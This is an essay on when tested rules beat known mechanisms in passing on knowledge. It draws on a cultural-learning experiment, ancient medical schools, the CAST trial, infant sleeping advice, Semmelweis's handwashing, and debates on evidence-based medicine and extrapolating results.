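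In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) tested directly whether stability affects the kind of advice that survives. They asked 1,093 people to play an online fishing game in groups that ran for six generations. Players chose a bait, saw which fish it caught, and left a message for later players. Some fish were worth more than others, and their values never changed. In half the groups, each bait tended to catch the same kind of fish throughout, while in the others the baits' usual catches were swapped with each new generation.

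The researchers passed on more messages from players who had chosen the right bait, but told no one about this selection or that the baits might change. They also gave players no reliable information about which fish were worth most. By the last generation of the stable groups, 96 percent of messages mentioned a bait and only 24 percent a fish. In the changing groups, 79 percent mentioned a fish. Selection had favoured messages about the procedure, which bait to use, when the same bait kept working, and messages about the goal, which fish to catch, when the right bait changed.

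About 80 percent of the final messages in the changing groups still also mentioned a bait. In most of these, the player explained which bait caught which fish. The explanation was true when written but usually false for the next reader. Performance improved measurably over the generations only in the stable groups. Players in the changing groups would probably have given better advice by naming the best fish and leaving out the bait.

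## When a tested rule is safer than a known mechanism

In the stable version of the fishing game, players needed only the name of a bait, and an explanation would have added little. Greek doctors began arguing about a similar question in the 3rd century BCE. The Rationalists thought a doctor had to know the hidden causes of a disease to treat it properly. The Empiricists thought that nobody could know such causes and that doctors should rely on remedies that had worked before.

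### Likeness or cause

Celsus, in *Of Medicine, in Eight Books*, set out the positions of the Empiricists and the Rationalists in the 1st century CE. The Empiricists cared about what relieves a disease, not what causes it. They pointed out that the Rationalists could not agree about digestion. Some thought the stomach ground food up, others thought food cooked or rotted there, and one school thought it passed into the body raw. An Empiricist could leave this unsettled, because experience showed which foods patients digested easily. The Empiricists also argued that if reasoning made people good doctors, philosophers would be the best doctors.

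Galen, a Greek doctor of the 2nd century CE, had studied with both schools. In *On the Sects for Beginners* he wrote that they mostly gave the same treatments for the same diseases but disagreed about how to find those treatments. An Empiricist who met an unfamiliar disease tried the remedy for the most similar disease he knew. The school called this "transition to the similar", and also used it to go from one part of the body to another or from one remedy to another. If quinces helped with diarrhoea and the doctor had none, he might try medlars, another astringent fruit. The similarity was only a reason to try medlars, and he trusted them once they had worked. A Rationalist would ask which property of quinces stopped the diarrhoea and look for anything else that had it.

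The Rationalist's method can reach much further than likeness, which would lead almost anybody to replace lemons with limes and nobody to replace them with sprouted beans. But the Rationalist needs a true account of the cause, and nearly all the ancient accounts were false, including those that blamed disease on unbalanced humours, blocked pores or blood leaking into arteries that were supposed to hold air. A doctor who reasoned faultlessly from any of these would find a good remedy only by luck.

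The Empiricists' caution also had a drawback. According to Explore Galen's *Medical Sects*, Galen objected most to their refusal to dissect bodies, which they thought unnecessary because doctors could learn enough anatomy by looking at wounds. Celsus suggested a compromise: doctors would keep studying hidden causes but not base their treatments on them.

Experience was a less reliable guide than the Empiricists supposed. Doctors of both schools bled patients, and every patient who recovered seemed to confirm that bleeding worked. In the 1830s the Paris doctor Pierre Louis compared 77 pneumonia patients by when they were first bled. Eighteen of the 41 bled in the first four days died, as did 9 of the 36 bled later. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, calculate that chance would produce a difference this large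 about one time in ten, so Louis had not shown that early bleeding was harmful. His figures also did not support the belief, drawn from two thousand years of experience, that it helped.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. By the 1980s doctors knew that these patients were more likely than other survivors to die suddenly, and that an extra beat at the wrong moment could make the heart's rhythm chaotic. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so it seemed that they would prevent sudden deaths, and many doctors prescribed them for this.

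The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987. The researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. Only patients for whom it did entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The first step of the supposed mechanism, suppressing extra heartbeats, had therefore already worked in everyone who took a drug in the main trial.

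NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the results for encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. They kept testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

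Extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a badly damaged heart. If so, suppressing them would not have treated the damage. This would explain why the drugs did no good, but not why they killed people. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, say that the drugs set off a second, unsuspected mechanism. The usual account is that they slow electrical signals in the heart, and that in damaged muscle a slowed signal can circle round and start the chaotic rhythm doctors were trying to prevent.

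A doctor would not have discovered the problem from her own patients. She could see the extra beats disappear from the tracing within days. With 20 such patients on the drugs, she would expect one or two deaths in ten months instead of one or none, and she already knew that heart attack survivors sometimes die. She could have detected the difference only by comparing many patients.

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against both drugs for heart attack survivors whose extra beats cause few or no symptoms. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for some rhythm disorders in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy. The trial included no such people, so it could not show whether flecainide was safe for them.

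CAST was an unusually clear case of a common failure. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* gives another, the failed prediction that oestrogen would reduce deaths from heart disease by lowering fats in the blood. Nearly all drugs that enter human trials have a plausible mechanism, but only about one in ten reaches the market. Plausibility still helps researchers choose what to test, because they can't run trials of every substance.

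### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

The error about heart drugs came to light within two years of the start of the trial, but advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts lasted about 45 years. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) reports finding it in British books and pamphlets dating from 1943 to 1988. The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock, whose *Baby and Child Care* sold in the millions, recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in 1955 but on their fronts in 1956. He later explained that a baby who vomits while lying on its back is more likely to choke.

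This sounds reasonable, but the windpipe lies in front of the gullet. When a baby is on its back, the windpipe is on top, and vomit would have to run uphill to get into it. When the baby is on its front, the windpipe is underneath, so vomit can run down into it.

According to Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), a study in 1944 found that 68 percent of babies who had died suddenly were on their fronts, at a time when babies did not usually sleep that way. Abramson, the pathologist who noticed this, thought the bedding had suffocated them, and New York's health department began a campaign against the position. The next year a paediatrician called Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and found that the oxygen they were breathing fell only under a rubber sheet. The campaign did not last. Woolley had produced evidence against suffocation by bedding, but that did not explain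 why so many of the babies who died had been on their fronts.

Gilbert and colleagues pooled the studies that compared babies who had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) with healthy babies. When the two studies available by 1970 are combined, the odds of death are about three times as high for babies who slept on their front as for those who slept on their back, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 7.5 times. But nobody combined them at the time, and no further study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, although several researchers had collected data.

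Campaigns against front sleeping began around 1990, and SIDS then fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the earlier advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the figure for England and Wales crude. They calculated it by assuming that, without the advice, the death rate throughout that period would have been as low as it was in the year after the campaign.

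The effects of the advice were also partly hidden because families who follow official advice tend to be at lower risk for other reasons, such as having more money. To take invented figures, if front sleeping tripled a baby's risk, but the families who chose it had a third of the usual risk, their babies would die no more often than anyone else's. In the real studies, the odds of death for babies who slept on their fronts were 2.95 times those for babies who slept on their backs while the old advice was in force, and 6.91 times afterwards. So even a tested rule can look safe because of who follows it. Random allocation would have avoided this problem, but no one could ethically assign babies to a position that might kill them.

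Researchers still do not fully know why front sleeping is dangerous, though one likely reason is that it makes babies harder to rouse. Parents did not have to know the reason before changing how they put babies to sleep. It would also be easy to make a new argument for the old advice. *Sleep position and sleep apnea in newborns* notes that older children and adults with sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops, tend to have it worse on their backs. This argument is at least as plausible as Spock's about choking, but the fall in deaths is much better evidence than either.

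### Chlorine washing in Vienna

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good result because the explanation seems wrong. The standard example is the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. The hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on different days of the week. Doctors and medical students staffed the first, and midwives staffed the second. Childbed fever, an infection after birth, killed many more women in the doctors' clinic.

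*Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) includes a translated account by Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg doctor who visited in 1847. Wieger mentions that the hospital had once made the two clinics exchange wards, and the deaths then occurred in the doctors' new ward. This was good evidence that the cause was not in the building, which also counted against the foul air that miasma theory would blame.

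In 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a knife cut his finger during an autopsy. His body showed the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students, who unlike midwives did autopsies, were carrying particles from corpses to the women they examined. From about May he made everyone in the doctors' clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, which removed the smell of the corpses.

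The first rule was to wash on entering the ward. Two setbacks led him to change it:

| Date | What happened | What Semmelweis concluded | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1847 | Doctors began their rounds with a woman who had an infected cancer of the womb, and 11 of the next 12 women they examined fell ill | Living patients can also be a source | Wash before every examination |
| November 1847 | Deaths rose again after a woman with an infected knee arrived | In a bad case the air of the room can carry the matter | Isolate such patients |

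Someone who knew only that people should wash after an autopsy would have had no reason to make either change. Semmelweis's explanation was incomplete, since he blamed decaying matter itself and didn't know about the bacteria in it. But decaying matter was likely to contain bacteria, so the mistake did little harm in these cases.

Before the washing began, more than 7 percent of the mothers in the doctors' clinic died each year. In 1848, the first full year of washing, 1.27 percent died. The rate in the midwives' clinic that year was 1.33 percent, so the gap between the two clinics had disappeared.

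### Why his colleagues objected

*Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, a 2025 article, gives the usual account, in which obstetricians preferred their own theories and perhaps could not bear to think that they had infected their patients. In many versions, they also stopped washing their hands when Semmelweis lost his post in 1849, and women began to die again.

Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, examined the hospital's figures. Semmelweis's successor, Carl Braun, attacked his theory but seems to have kept the washing. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, the clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. At the 1846 rate, it would have had about 2,200 more. Braun believed that childbed fever had thirty possible causes, and he listed infection from corpses as number 28.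 That gave him enough reason to wash, though he rejected Semmelweis's claim that decaying matter was the *only* cause.

For nearly five years, the procedure worked almost as well under Braun, who rejected the explanation. Lynøe and colleagues note that mortality then reached 9.1 percent in 1854, although the washing officially continued. Semmelweis suspected that Braun's attitude had made the students careless. If he was right, this is an example of people neglecting a rule once they stop believing the reason for it. But it is only a suspicion, and by 1858 the rate was back to about 2 percent.

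Kadar and Croft think the main objection was different. In 1850 a Paris medical journal commented that "a completely different circumstance" might have caused the fall in deaths after the washing began, since everyone knew how much epidemics of childbed fever fluctuated. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, thought the same.

This objection was stronger than it looks today. In 1841 the monthly death rate ranged from under 1 percent to over 22 percent. In the first three months of 1847, before anyone used chlorine, it was already below 4 percent. Semmelweis's supporters weakened their case in December 1847 by publishing a comparison that used only April and May, two very bad months, to represent the period before the washing. But the results for 1848 were much harder to explain as a fluctuation. If an epidemic had faded, deaths should have fallen in both clinics, and the doctors' patients should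 still have died at a higher rate than the midwives'.

Another critic, Professor Levy of Copenhagen, argued that there was too little matter under a doctor's fingernails to kill anyone. His objection would have been fair if the cause were a poison, but it was a microbe, which neither Levy nor Semmelweis knew.

Historians and philosophers still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to Semmelweis. Dana Tulodziecki's *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013) argues that he was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for. Kadar and Croft say Tulodziecki also suggests that he lost credibility by announcing two earlier versions of the "only cause", and they reply that he never published them. Lynøe and colleagues think doctors might have accepted the washing if Semmelweis had presented it as a "black box", giving the results without the theory. Braun's behaviour gives this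 some support. But Semmelweis needed the theory to work out that doctors should wash between patients, and that change helps explain why the 1848 results were so much better than those of 1847.

Klein could reasonably doubt that washing had caused the improvement, but that doubt did not settle whether doctors should wash their hands. Suppose a doctor in 1848 gave the theory only a one in ten chance of being right, and thought that washing, if it worked, would prevent 6 deaths per 100 births. In a clinic with 3,500 births a year, he should still have expected washing to save 21 women a year on average (3,500 × 0.06 × 0.1). The drawbacks were sore hands and the use of some chlorine.

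### Should trials outrank mechanisms?

In 1979 a Canadian task force on health checks ranked the evidence it had used. It put randomised trials first, then studies that compared groups without randomising them, and expert opinion last. Evidence-based medicine made such rankings famous in the 1990s, as a movement that wanted doctors to rely on these studies instead of on authority and theory. *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence‐based medicine era* explains that its supporters judged treatments by what happened to patients, such as whether they died, and not by whether the theory made sense.

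Random allocation lets chance decide who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average, even in ways that nobody has thought of. In a causal graph, it removes every arrow that leads into the treatment, and the researchers do not need to know what those arrows were.

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish that A causes B, researchers need both evidence that the two go together, such as a trial's result, and evidence of a mechanism that links them. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) defend the current version of this thesis in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* A correlation may come from chance, a biased study or a hidden common cause, but if A causes B, there must be a mechanism strong enough to account for the size of the effect.

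How strict the thesis is depends on what counts as evidence of a mechanism. If doctors had to know how the mechanism works, they could not have said that aspirin relieved pain until 1971, when John Vane explained how it does so, more than seventy years after it went on sale. Russo and Williamson's followers do not require this, and they accept that a good trial is itself some evidence that a mechanism exists. A large enough set of good trials might therefore satisfy them without any separate study of the mechanism, in which case they would disagree with their opponents less than it seems.

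CAST does not refute the thesis, because the heart drugs were backed only by a mechanism, with no evidence of longer survival. Howick worries about what would happen in practice. Drug companies would like regulators to give more weight to mechanisms, because showing that a drug suppresses extra beats is much quicker than showing that it saves lives. Jones and colleagues discuss aducanumab, which US regulators approved in 2021 largely because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The evidence that it helped patients was weak, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug.

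Jones and colleagues answer that their approach should make approval harder, since it requires both kinds of evidence. They add that trials and laboratory studies tend to go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them is more convincing than either alone. This is persuasive as long as regulators insist on both. But Jones and colleagues also report an argument by Andreoletti and Teira that favours simple rules. If officials have to weigh all the evidence, a company can try to persuade them. This is harder if the rule is to approve a drug after two positive trials, and outsiders can check whether officials have followed it.

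Greenhalgh (2026), in *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading*, doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of evidence. Building on a 2026 paper by Phyllis Illari and Russo, Greenhalgh argues that researchers already rely on mechanisms to decide whom to treat, when to treat them, and what to measure. The table shows three of Greenhalgh's examples.

| Trial | What researchers had to know | What would otherwise have gone wrong |
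|---|---|---|
| Folic acid to prevent spina bifida and similar defects | The tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord closes by about day 28 of pregnancy | Women who started at their first antenatal visit would have been too late, so the trial would have found no benefit |
| Tamoxifen for breast cancer | It acts on oestrogen receptors, which some tumours lack | An average over all patients would have been too low for one group and too high for the other |
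| Nicotine replacement for smokers | The body turns nicotine into cotinine, the substance that tests for smoking usually detect | People who had quit with the help of nicotine gum would have counted as smokers |

A badly timed trial of folic acid could have been large, randomised and free of every bias on the usual checklists, and anyone ranking it by design alone would have put it at the top. Vitamin D may be a real example of the same problem. Large recent trials have found little general benefit from supplements, but most of the participants already had enough of the vitamin. Lind would likewise have found little benefit from lemons if he had given them to healthy sailors who ate fresh cabbage every day.

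Greenhalgh admits that this does not help anyone choose between two plausible mechanisms. Researchers have detailed methods for judging the quality of a trial but nothing comparable for judging a mechanism. Howick warned in 2011 about "just-so stories", which sound like explanations but have little supporting evidence. Greenhalgh thinks that warning remains largely unanswered.

### Taking a trial's result elsewhere

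Even a perfect trial shows only what happened to the people in it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses the example of a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which gave mothers and young children extra food, health care and advice. Howick and colleagues report that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among the youngest children. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families often used the food to replace what they would have bought, or gave it to someone else. The project taught mothers about nutrition, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law decided who ate what.

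No amount of data from Tamil Nadu would have revealed this, even with the transport formula. Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton have argued more generally that trial results are useful only in combination with other kinds of evidence, as *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health* explains.

Howick and colleagues agree about the problem but doubt that mechanisms solve it. If advisers had spotted the difficulty in time and arranged to hand the food directly to mothers, husbands and mothers-in-law might have resented this and taken it out on the mothers. This backlash is hypothetical, but it illustrates how people can understand why one plan fails and still not foresee what the next will do. One remedy they suggest is to introduce a measure slowly and change it in response to what happens. In Bangladesh, trying the plan in a few villages would probably have been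 enough to show where the food was going.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, identified a deeper difficulty he called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers often want to know whether something that harms rats will also harm people. They can extrapolate from rats if the mechanism is the same in both. But to find that out, they seem to need to know already how the mechanism works in people, which would make the rat studies unnecessary.

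Steel's answer was to compare only the steps where the two species are likely to differ. His example is aflatoxin, a poison made by a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It causes liver cancer much more readily in rats than in mice, so researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to its effect on people.

| Step | Mice | Rats | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body converts aflatoxin into another form | Yes, and faster than the others | Yes | Yes |
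| A second reaction makes it harmless | Very effectively | Much less effectively | Much less effectively |
| What remains damages DNA | Little remains | Yes | Yes, in cells in the laboratory |
| Liver cancer | Much less likely | Likely | To be predicted |

The two animals differ at the second step, and people resemble rats there, so the rat is the better guide. Differences at earlier steps matter only if they cause later ones, so researchers can often skip those steps.

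Howick and colleagues reply that Steel's argument is still circular, because he needed studies of human material at each step, and they think those studies make the rat studies redundant. This goes too far, because the human studies used samples and cells and, as Howick and colleagues themselves complain, did not show whether anybody got cancer. The rat studies supplied that last step. Testing how human blood or liver cells handle a poison is far easier than feeding it to people and waiting twenty years.

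It is harder to answer their objection that the method works only if researchers have found all the steps that matter. In CAST they had not, so comparing how well the drugs suppressed extra beats in two groups of patients would have missed how the drugs killed people. Howick and colleagues also doubt that mechanisms discovered in the laboratory work the same way in patients. Their example is St John's wort, a herbal remedy. It boosts liver enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, but in one clinical study it did not lower the level of certain steroid hormones. The example is weak because St John's wort does make several other medicines less effective in patients.

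Howick and colleagues still think mechanisms are useful, most often as a warning. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but when doctors gave it to older patients, some of them died. Doctors had good reason to expect trouble beforehand, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people have weaker livers. The tested rule was dangerous here because doctors applied it to patients older than those in the trials.

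A warning like this needs less evidence than a new treatment does. If the worry about old people's livers had been mistaken, giving older patients a lower dose or running a small trial in them would have done little harm, whereas patients died when doctors treated extra heartbeats on the basis of a mistaken theory.

A doctor can also use a mechanism to choose which trial to follow. Most strokes happen because something blocks an artery in the brain, but some happen because an artery bursts. Aspirin helps patients after the first kind and may harm them after the second, and the two can look alike at the bedside. Before giving aspirin, a doctor therefore orders a brain scan to find out which kind the patient has had, then relies on trials of the drug for that kind of stroke.
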